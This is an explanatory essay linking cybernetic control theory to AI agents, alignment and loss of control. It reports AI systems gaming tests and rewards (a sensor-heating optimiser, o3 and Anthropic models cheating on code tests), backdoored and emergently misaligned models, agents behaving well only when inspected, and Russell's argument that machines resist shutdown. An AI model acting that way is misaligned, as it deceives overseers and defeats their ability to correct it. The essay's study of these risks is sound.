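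In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose translating an AI agent's working loop directly into the terms of cybernetics. The agent's context, the text in front of the model at a given moment, is the state of the system. The model's rule for choosing actions is the regulator, and the result of each action is the feedback. They describe a failure they call feedback blindness, in which a model repeats its earlier plan without using the result it has just received. Their remedy is a harness, software around the model that intercepts tool results and returns them in a form the model has to deal with.

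Wang and colleagues take the gains from harnesses as evidence that closing the loop matters, which is plausible. Their analogy with classical control is weaker on how the error is measured. They write the classical feedback law as the gain multiplied by the difference between the reference value and the output. For a heater with a gain of 4 and a target of 20 degrees, that is 4 × (20 − T), where T is the measured temperature. An instruction to repair a program and the resulting error message are not numbers, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. A test, a person or another model has to assess how far the result is from the request, and the loop can correct only the shortcomings that this assessment detects.

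Wang and colleagues also point out that an agent's target may change during a long task. As the context fills up with error messages and partial results, the original instruction may lose its influence on what the agent does, which they call goal drift. They propose a fast loop that puts the instruction back into the context at intervals, and a slow loop that revises the goal, or asks a person, if the agent keeps failing. A thermostat does not have this problem, because its setting stays the same however long the heating runs.

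### How many responses a regulator needs

A controller can be stable and still lack the means to do its job. It needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Ross Ashby, the British cyberneticist who built the homeostat, formulated this principle as the law of requisite variety.

In a simple example, a disturbance moves the single pointer on a clock face to any of the 12 hours, and a regulator then has to bring it as close as possible to one fixed position. The regulator can only turn the pointer forward by 0, 4 or 8 hours. If it leaves the pointer alone at hours 1 to 4, turns it by 8 from hours 5 to 8, and turns it by 4 from hours 9 to 12, the pointer always ends at 1, 2, 3 or 4.

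No plan can reduce the number of outcomes below four. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the regulator must use at least one response for four or more disturbances. Turning the pointer by a fixed amount moves different starting hours to different final hours, so those disturbances lead to at least four different outcomes. Wang and colleagues state the law in logarithmic form, where the variety left in the outcome is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator. Here, that minimum is log 12 − log 3 = log 4.

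The argument assumes that no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. If the clock also had a reset lever that sent the pointer to 12 from any hour, that one response would be enough for all 12 disturbances. Wang and colleagues omit this condition from their general statement that complete control requires at least as much variety in the regulator as in the system.

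This omission matters for AI oversight. An overseer who can only approve or reject an agent's work may let many kinds of fault through. Cutting the power to a computer is more like the reset lever, because it ends the computation whatever the fault was. A crude response can therefore deal with many kinds of fault, if people are willing to lose the useful work too and the agent has nothing running elsewhere.

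The disturbances that a language model faces are also hard to count. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, but most of the differences between them are irrelevant to what a user wants. The law becomes useful only after somebody has decided which differences matter. This is easy for a heater, because only the temperature matters.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

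A regulator with 12 responses still needs a way to choose the right one. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that the best regulators choose by being models of what they regulate. People who write about AI still cite their paper, often by its title alone.

In their set-up, the outcome depends on both an event in the system and the regulator's response. They count a regulator as successful if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, as low as possible. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a three-to-one split has about 0.81 bits, and a single certain outcome has 0 bits.

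The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds differently to the same event, with different outcomes. If it always gave the response that leads to the more common outcome, the outcomes would be less spread out and their entropy would fall. So a regulator that keeps entropy as low as possible varies its response to an event only when the outcome stays the same. The simplest such regulator gives one fixed response to each event in the system. Conant and Ashby call this correspondence between events and responses a model.

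In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". People usually model something by reconstructing how it works from limited information, but the regulator in the proof has perfect information about the system from the start. It could copy each event to its output and still count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that in some systems the regulator could even give the same response to every event.

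A low-entropy outcome is not necessarily a good one. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader imagined a city where rubbish tends to pile up in the streets. A regulator that fights the rubbish will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, while one that does nothing gets streets that are always full of it. By Conant and Ashby's measure, the regulator that does nothing is better because its outcome has lower entropy. Another commenter defended Conant and Ashby by saying that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. That is a fair reading of their paper, but the theorem then offers little to anyone who wants a regulator to produce what people want.

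Wentworth then proved a stronger result. Suppose someone can visit a warehouse only once and will later have to make decisions about its stock, without knowing in advance which ones. They want to keep their notes as short as possible. If every fact about the stock could affect some later decision, the shortest notes that still allow the best decisions must contain exactly what the visit revealed about the stock, so they can fairly be called a "model" of it. Wentworth's conditions are that the regulator decides optimally, that information arrives at different times, that the regulator stores as little of it as possible, and that the later information can pose enough different problems. A reader suggested that a trained network's parameters serve as the notes, because they store information from training for use on later inputs. Wentworth broadly agreed but added that each application would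 need a careful set-up. No real network meets the conditions exactly, since none makes perfect decisions with the least possible stored information.

Artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, take this as a sign that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem does not easily generalise, and they rework the intuition behind it in another form. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, still treat the theorem as a tool for designing AI, and describe a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system. The original proof does not establish this match, because it allows a regulator to respond to many events in the same way.

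### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked a related question about agents that can pursue many goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things people call "world models". Richens and colleagues define the term narrowly, as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

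Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door some fraction of the time, and that only the robot has experience of the door. A questioner lets the robot succeed if the door opens at most 30 times in the next 100 presses, or if it opens more than 30 times, and the robot's first move commits it to one of these goals. A capable robot picks the more likely one. By changing the number 30 and watching where the robot's choice switches, the questioner can work out roughly how often the door opens. The robot's choices therefore contain this information, whatever its internal design.

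The theorem puts a limit on the error of such an estimate. If the true probability is P, the agent can handle goals with up to n successive parts, and its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.05 when n = 201. The limit is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. So an agent can be very capable by this measure and still have learned almost nothing about unlikely events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

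The theorem assumes an agent that never fails too badly on any of the relevant goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke this assumption, in an artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. So the result does not seem to need perfect reliability, at least in a very small world.

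They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. The thermostat is this kind of agent because it responds to the present temperature, and neither this theorem nor Conant and Ashby's gives any reason to look for a model of the room inside it.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent can observe its whole environment and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't meet these conditions, and also shows that even less general agents contain enough information to construct a model. Neither paper shows that an agent uses this information to plan, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent contains it.

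### Control as setting and achieving goals

These theorems concern how well a regulator does its task, not who chose the task. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that even people who write at length about losing control to AI often do not first define control. They define it as the ability both to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not bound to come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This definition excludes control over the sunrise, which would happen without anyone's help.

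According to Chin and colleagues, an office manager who wants to keep a building within 2 degrees of 20 °C must meet four requirements to be in control. The manager must be able to set the goal and change it later. The heating must have a working loop that senses the temperature, decides what to do and acts. It must also have requisite variety, which here means enough power for a blizzard and frequent enough readings, unlike a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Finally, if parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the manager's.

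The last requirement hardly matters for a heating system, but it matters for a delivery company. The company sets routes and offers bonuses, but its drivers decide how to drive. Chin and colleagues argue that enforcing alignment usually reduces variety, because a driver with strict orders has fewer ways to respond to a closed road. Similarly, an AI agent that has to ask permission for every command can do less damage, but it copes less well with situations its instructions don't cover.

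Under this definition, people can lose control to AI without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine has lost some control over its own work. The definition therefore improves on those that count only an AI system's escape from its operators, but it is very broad. An office with a boiler too weak for a blizzard has also lost some control, so anyone who uses the definition to discuss catastrophe needs a separate measure of how serious the loss is.

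Chin and colleagues rely on Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates, but the 1970 proof does not support it. The claim is still sensible advice for anyone who has to plan several steps ahead, and Richens and colleagues would be a better source for it.

Nosrati and colleagues make larger claims for control theory. They describe instructions to a language model, edits to its parameters and changes to its internal activity as ways of steering it, and they hope for models "as trustworthy and robust as their electromechanical counterparts". For some designs of language model, they propose analysing controllability (whether inputs can bring the system into any chosen state), observability (whether its outputs reveal its state) and stability. They expect this to keep the outputs "bounded" and reliable. Bounded outputs are a reasonable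 aim for a motor, whose speed should stay within limits, but a language model's outputs can be bounded and still be false or help somebody do harm.

### When the controlled system has information about its controller

A controller can work without an exact model of the machine it corrects. Integral control brings a room to 20 degrees without any figure for the heat loss. It needs only moderate corrections, a heater that warms the room more when its output rises, and a thermometer whose reading follows the room's temperature. A common objection to comparing trained models with such machines is that engineers understand the machines they control, whereas nobody can write down how a large model will respond to a correction. The thermostat example shows that this objection is too strong as a general claim.

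Developers of a trained model cannot take the effect of a correction for granted as the designer of a heater can, because further training against an unwanted behaviour may reduce it in the cases they test and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Monitoring may also be unreliable, because an AI agent may have information about the people and programs that monitor it, whereas a room contains no information about its thermostat. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's safety policy for 2026 lists a model's awareness of monitors and its ability to behave differently in response to them among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, though this does not show that Meta's models have these capabilities.

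In the controller's equation, such behaviour would make the measured error differ from the actual error. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts except on Mondays, when somebody inspects it. If the actual error is 10 and the measured error is 0, the next error is 10 − k × 0 = 10. Neither a larger k nor a faster response would reduce the error, and the inspector's measurements would show no problem with the loop.

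Conant and Ashby called the regulated system the regulator's "opponent", but their proof takes the probabilities of events in that system as fixed. They allowed for slow changes over time, to which the regulator would adapt, but not for a system that changes its behaviour in response to the regulator. When each side can adapt to the other, the problem belongs to game theory, and Chin and colleagues leave that extension of their framework to later work.

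The results on world models make the problem more credible but do not show that it is common. If an agent can pursue long and varied goals in an environment that includes its overseers, it may have to learn how they react, just as the robot learned about the door. The theorems do not establish whether it would use that information against them.

For systems whose internals are unknown, Wang and colleagues recommend trying many inputs, observing the outputs and treating every assumption as provisional. Their advice is for agents exploring unfamiliar software, but people could apply it to the agents. The method works well on software that behaves the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. In the Monday inspection example, the inspector could come on random days instead, and the measured error would again follow the actual error as long as the agent could not detect an inspection. A thermostat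 designer never needs such precautions, because a room warms up the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

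## How a goal gets into a machine

The equations of feedback work for any target, but they don't explain where the target came from or whether it makes sense to call it the machine's own goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave an early answer that makes no reference to a mind. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. The device would have used tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

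### Purpose without a mind

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at how an object changes its surroundings and how outside events change it, not at what it is made of. They called its behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. Most machines fail this test. A roulette wheel is built to produce results with no direction. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final position. A torpedo that seeks its target passes, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

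"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal are used to keep reducing the error. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. This is not quite consistent with the paper's claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. One possible explanation is that the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike, though not during it.

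Teleology had a poor reputation among scientists because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Feedback avoids this problem. As *The Engineering of Purpose* explains, the causes form a loop, but none of them lies in the future. The torpedo turns because of the signal it is receiving now, not because of the later explosion.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even a motionless object has "behavior" under the definition if the things around it are moving. The definition of purpose has a similar weakness. A clockwork toy that crosses the floor until it hits a wall runs on its own stored energy and ends up in a definite relation to the wall, so an observer could interpret hitting the wall as its goal.

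Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some irritation that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their main example, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a human driver.

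Whether the car's goal is to kill the man or only to close the distance to him may not matter for describing the chase, but it would matter if he climbed a tree. A driver who wanted him dead might get out or wait for him to come down, while a mechanism that only closes the distance would drive into the trunk. The chase was consistent with both goals, so watching it could not show which one the car had.

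Requiring feedback excludes the clockwork toy but doesn't settle what counts as having a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines two traditional signs of a goal, that a system can reach the same state from many starting points and that it returns there after a disturbance. The kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water show both signs, but so does a marble in a bowl, which nobody thinks has a goal.

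The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed extra conditions to avoid attributing a goal to a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. On one interpretation, at least two independent variables must govern the system. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. This pendulum meets the condition but has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Nagel later required the balance between disturbance and correction to depend on how the system is put together. For example, if someone disconnects Watt's governor from the engine, its arms no longer follow the engine's speed. But the marble also stops returning if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

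An engineer can accept a definition of "goal" broad enough to include a marble, as long as nobody expects the marble to do anything except roll. Another of Bedau's points matters more for machines. If a system's goal is whatever state it keeps returning to, then a faulty system that keeps returning to the wrong state has the wrong goal by definition.

### A lamp beside the thermostat

Suppose a lamp keeps a thermostat's sensor 3 °C warmer than the room. With the dial at 20 °C, the heating switches off when the sensor reaches 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating brings it back to 17 °C. An observer who measured only the room temperature would conclude that the thermostat's goal is 17 °C. Examining the mechanism would show that the thermostat holds its sensor at 20 °C and that the cold room is a side effect of the lamp. To bring the room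 to 20 °C, the owner can move the lamp or turn the dial to 23 °C.

Now remove the lamp and replace the thermostat with a machine that can choose among many actions. Its instruction is to bring the sensor to 20 degrees as cheaply as possible. Without heating, the room would stay at 14. Keeping the whole room one degree warmer costs 10 units of energy an hour, while keeping only the sensor one degree warmer costs 1 unit. If the machine warms the room by r degrees and the sensor by a further s degrees, then:

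r + s = 6

cost = 10r + s

| Plan | Room | Sensor | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 20 °C | 20 °C | 60 |
| Heat the room halfway and the sensor the rest | 17 °C | 20 °C | 33 |
| Heat only the sensor | 14 °C | 20 °C | 6 |

The new machine heats the sensor and leaves the room cold. The old thermostat's reading was also wrong, but by 3 degrees in any weather. On a night when the unheated room would fall to 5 degrees, the thermostat still keeps it at 17, while the new machine lets it fall to 5.

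The owner's old remedy of turning up the dial also stops working, because setting it to 23 makes the new machine heat the sensor by another 3 degrees. Adding a second sensor on the far wall doesn't help much either, because heating both takes only 2 units per degree. With eleven sensors, heating the room takes fewer units than heating the sensors, but the machine will heat the room only until it finds a method that takes even fewer, such as changing the readings in software.

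### Controllers and optimisers

Both machines act on the same reading but arrive at an action differently. In *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, Abram Demski (2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. A selection process can try out many candidates, score them and keep the best, as a program does when it compares plans before carrying one out. A controller, such as the thermostat or the guided missile, acts on the world as it goes and cannot take an action back.

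A controller can operate more than one thing. A thermostat switches only one, but an autopilot may move several control surfaces and still follow a fixed rule from readings to movements. Many systems combine control with selection. Samuel's checkers program selected a move by looking ahead and comparing the possibilities, then made that move and could not take it back. The machine that heats its sensor does the same with heating plans.

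An ordinary thermostat's contact is either open or closed, so an engineer can list and check everything the device might do. For a machine that searches for the best action, the builder supplies a range of possible actions and a way of scoring them. The machine then does whatever scores best, which may be something the builder never considered.

In *The Ground of Optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) starts instead from physical behaviour. Flint says a system optimises if it tends towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system does not need to search for anything, so a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies. Bedau uses this kind of case as a counterexample, but accepting it does little harm to Flint's account, because the definition is not meant to capture purpose. The definition also gives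 a way to compare systems by the disturbances they can overcome.

In the heating example, both machines tend towards a sensor reading of 20. The thermostat fails if the boiler breaks, but a machine with many actions may still reach that reading. If the owner unplugs the little heater beside the sensor, the machine can move on to the next easiest plan. A mistaken target therefore matters more in a system that overcomes many disturbances, because the system may also overcome the owner's attempts to correct the target.

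Training a model by gradient descent resembles selection, since it repeatedly measures how well a set of parameters does and moves to a better one. The fact that developers optimised a model this way doesn't show whether it compares plans itself or only reacts usefully to its inputs.

### The wish, the stated goal and the learned goal

A thermostat's owner wants a comfortable room, but the goal stated to the machine is a sensor reading of 20 degrees. Old and new machines share this gap between the wish and the stated goal. It ruined the owner of the bottle factory, and Wiener was describing it when he wrote about the purpose put into the machine. With a thermostat, someone looking for the fault need look no further, because the device works to the number on the dial.

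The goal a model learns in training can also differ from the goal its developers stated. Developers state a goal as a loss or reward function, but the trained parameters need not contain that function, and there may be no reward once the model is in use. If several goals would have produced the same good results in training, developers cannot tell from those results which one the model learned. Alignment researchers call the problem of stating the right goal outer alignment, and the problem of getting the trained model to pursue it inner alignment.

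Unlike fixed automation, an early learning machine did have this gap. Samuel's program chose its moves by a learned score, so if training had given mobility too much weight, the program would have pursued mobility even in positions where that lost the game. Samuel could at least have seen the excess weight by looking at the program's weights.

Alicea and colleagues consider the cybernetic definition of goal-directedness consistent with reinforcement learning. The definition reasonably describes the training loop, because reward guides the changes to the model, but it does not identify the trained model's goal. They also warn that a regulator may lock on to a target that looks like the intended one without matching it, and that behaviour that looks purposeful often isn't.

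### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the standard demonstration of this gap, which uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level full of obstacles and enemies and earns its reward by reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places.

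The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies in the new levels, but they generally ran to the right-hand end and often missed the coin on the way. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one in new cases.

The reward was correct throughout, since it was given only for getting the coin. But two different rules could earn the same reward in training. Imagine 100 training levels, each worth one point. If every coin is at the far right, "get the coin" and "run to the end" both score 100. If two of the coins are somewhere off the direct route, "run to the end" scores only 98, so training can favour "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

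That remedy is easy for anyone who knows which two things always occur together in the training levels, as the experimenters did here because they had arranged it. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Collecting every key had worked well during training, and the rewards had never penalized it.

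The experiment shows that a correct reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. But these agents were small and the games were artificial, so it does not show how often this happens in large models. The agent may also have run to the right as a fixed reaction to walls and gaps rather than by comparing plans, though it misses the coin in either case.

### Narrow training, broad effects

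Since 2025, the most informative evidence has come from language models. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In a version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate reached 50 per cent in some cases.

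The study's most useful experiment was a control in which the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no hostile answers. Both models had learned to write the same kind of code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. With the changed requests, the examples fit an assistant that does what a teacher asks rather than one that harms its users.

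In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect in training environments that the company had actually used. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks. It learned to cheat by passing the tests without doing the work. It also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious requests, though the training had rewarded neither. When the instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

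In both studies, what a model learned depended on more than the outputs that training encouraged. The heater, by contrast, does the same thing at 20 whatever the reason for turning its dial there. The studies provide little evidence about ordinary models, because Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples on purpose and MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the information about cheating. It is also unclear whether "goal" is the right word for what the models learned. A model that gives hostile answers to a fifth of the questions might have a lasting aim, or it might sometimes imitate a hostile character.

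### Russell's case against fixed objectives

*Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019) collects 25 essays on AI that use Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as a common reference point. Russell took the title of his essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener's sentence, and he turns Wiener's warning into a criticism of how people design AI. Designers usually give a machine an objective and build it to find the actions that best achieve that objective. Russell thinks this method itself is mistaken for very capable machines, because people cannot write down everything they care about.

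An incomplete objective does more damage in a better optimiser. Russell points out that an optimiser will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. In the heating example, the instruction left out the room, so the room got no heat. Russell adds that a machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because it cannot achieve its objective once off. He warns in the essay that a superintelligent machine's motivation to preserve itself for this reason "may be insuperable".

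Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves did not explain why a machine would resist its owner. In Russell's account, the resistance comes from the order the machine has been given. The machine needs no other interests, only the ability to work out that being switched off would stop it from carrying out the order.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) explains why such a machine could have a reason to let people stop it.

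Suppose a household machine is considering turning off the heating overnight. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the owner would welcome the saving, worth 6 points, and a 30 per cent chance that the cold would harm someone, worth −10. If the owner knows which is true, the machine can compare its options:

- Turn the heating off: 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2
- Do nothing: 0
- Propose it and let the owner refuse: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2

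Letting the owner decide is worth 3 points more than going ahead, which equals the expected harm that a refusal would prevent. A machine whose fixed objective was to save energy would gain nothing by asking, because a refusal could only reduce the saving.

The advantage of asking depends on the machine's uncertainty and the owner's judgement. If the machine puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent, asking gains only 0.1 points, so even a small penalty for interrupting the owner outweighs it. The machine would then go ahead, even if its estimate was badly wrong. If the owner decides wrongly more than about 42 per cent of the time, the machine also does better, by its own estimate, to act without asking.

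Russell's proposal mainly addresses the gap between what people want and the goal they state. If developers build the machine by training, they still have to find out whether it learned to be uncertain in the intended way. A trained agent might learn to ask permission in cases like those in training and act without asking in others, much as the CoinRun agents reached the coin only where it had always been.

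### Pinker's objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, from the same collection, the psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with explaining purpose through feedback and control, but rejects the idea that a machine might ruin people by pursuing its goal too literally. His examples of such a machine include one that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level and one that turns everything within reach into paper clips.

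Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they rely on two implausible premises. One is that designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The other is that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would make elementary mistakes about what people meant. Pinker argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He also considers the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context part of intelligence.

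Pinker's point about testing fits the heating example. The owner would notice the cold on the first morning and have the machine changed. Engineers develop technology in small steps and keep adjusting it, and Pinker credits this culture of safety with a fall of more than 95 per cent in the rates of industrial, domestic and transport deaths since their peaks in the early twentieth century. But he also says that regulators and engineers achieved this partly by learning from accident statistics. That method works when people can still correct the design after an accident, and Wiener was warning about accidents that leave them unable to do so.

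Competent people can also test a system thoroughly and still miss the problem. The CoinRun agent would have performed excellently on any number of levels with the coin at the far right. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so testers who did not know the phrase would probably have passed it.

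The other half of Pinker's argument, his dismissal of the literal-minded machine, assumes that good intentions come with intelligence. This conflicts with his answer earlier in the essay to the fear that clever machines will seek power. There he separates intelligence from motivation, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine may be clever enough to understand what people meant and still have no motivation to do it, just as a swindler can understand his victim's wishes without wanting to fulfil them.

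Russell makes a related reply in *Human Compatible*. He argues that the difficulty is that the machine's goals leave out some of what people care about, and nothing in the usual design makes it give weight to the rest. Balancing conflicting goals has never been the difficulty, because decision theory has long dealt with that. The machine that heats its sensor, for example, balances accuracy against cost perfectly. Russell also replies that the culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, which is what he sees himself as doing.

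### Models that understand instructions

When Pinker and Russell wrote their essays, neither could point to a machine that understood ordinary requests well. Pinker described the AI of the time as restricted to problems with well-defined inputs and outputs and an immediate, precise measure of success. That description no longer fits, because people now give language models many kinds of loosely worded tasks, and the models fill in much that the requests leave out.

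This supports Pinker on interpretation. A person who asks a current model for the cheapest way to bring a thermostat to 20 degrees would probably get advice about heating a room. Nobody had to explain what is wrong with warming the sensor with a lamp, because the model's training text contains plenty of information about why people heat rooms. Stories about wishes are a poor guide to how such a model handles a simple request. Russell's claim that people cannot write down everything they care about also matters less when the model doesn't need a complete list.

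But a model can have this information and act against it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, yet answered no when asked whether the user intended this. That answer was correct, so a failure to understand cannot explain the cheating. Training had rewarded passing the tests, and people still choose the measured quantity that training rewards. On this point the evidence favours Russell, and it also supports Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something.

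Language models fit Russell's proposal only in part. Developers do use human judgements as evidence of what people prefer, as he recommends, but the score they derive from those judgements is again a fixed objective during each round of training. A model may also ask a question before it does something drastic. That could come from uncertainty about what the user wants, as in the calculation about the heating, or from a habit learned in training because people rated such questions highly. Researchers can tell these apart by testing the model on decisions unlike those in its training and checking whether it still asks when a mistake would be serious.

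## Whether a machine can be understood from its construction

Testing a model on unfamiliar decisions gives some evidence of what it learned, but nobody can test every decision it will face. With many older machines, an engineer could also predict behavior from the construction. Someone who examined Watt's governor, for example, could work out what the valve would do at a speed nobody had tried. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deny that anyone can do this with a modern AI system. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call such systems "grown, not crafted". According to the book's online supplement, *Grown, Not Crafted*, these systems violate many assumptions that people usually make about human inventions.

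### What the phrase means

Soares explained the phrase in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Programmers write and roughly understand the procedure that uses data to shape a model, but they do not write the resulting model. If a model tries to escape from a laboratory during a test, nobody can find a line of code that sets escaping to "true" and change it to "false".

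Adding a second parameter to the one-parameter toy model shows why reading the parameters may not help us understand a model. Suppose the model multiplies its input first by u and then by v, and the right answer is three times the input. Training might stop at u = 2 and v = 1.5, or at u = 6 and v = 0.5, and both pairs work. Nobody can tell from u = 2 alone whether the model is correct. In a large model, the effect of one parameter may depend on many others.

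In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to gardening. A gardener can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov, as their example of a crafted machine. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they write that its builders could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would affect its play. Knowing this did not necessarily let the builders predict its moves. Samuel also knew what each weight in his checkers program measured, and he still lost to it. Modern AI therefore differs in how well people understand its parts, since people had already built machines whose behaviour they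 could not foresee.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, is more concerned with repair. His essay "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines", in Brockman's collection, says that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, usually gives the right results. But when it fails, he writes, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong and what should be fixed". The owner of the thermostat with a lamp beside it could trace the cold room to the lamp and move it, while a model's developers often have to change the training data, retrain the model and check whether the fault has gone.

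Soares gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. He says that OpenAI could only instruct the model to stop, which largely failed. In fact, OpenAI also restored an earlier version, which removed the fault. But it could do this without knowing what went wrong in the new version, so the episode still supports Pearl.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that the lack of understanding of how AI works is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in AFP, *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, 2025). People used tens of thousands of governors before anyone had a general theory of their stability, but the maker of a governor knew what each part was for and had chosen its dimensions. Ashby's homeostat is harder to reconcile with Amodei's claim, because Ashby deliberately left many of its settings to chance.

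### How the homeostat found its settings

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a machine of four connected units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three units and back to itself. These currents push the magnets one way or the other. Each unit receives four currents, and each current has a setting for its direction and one for its strength, making 32 settings in all.

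With some settings, the magnets come to rest in the centre and return there when pushed. With others, each movement strengthens the next and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

Ashby could adjust the settings by hand, or he could leave some of them to a stepping switch on each unit. Every switch had 25 positions, and he took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. The machine then worked as follows:

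1. The magnets move, which changes the currents, which move the magnets again.
2. If a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position.
3. The new position changes how incoming current acts on the magnet.
4. If the magnet stays far from the centre, the switch keeps moving from position to position.
5. When the magnets return to the centre, the relays open and the switches stay where they are.

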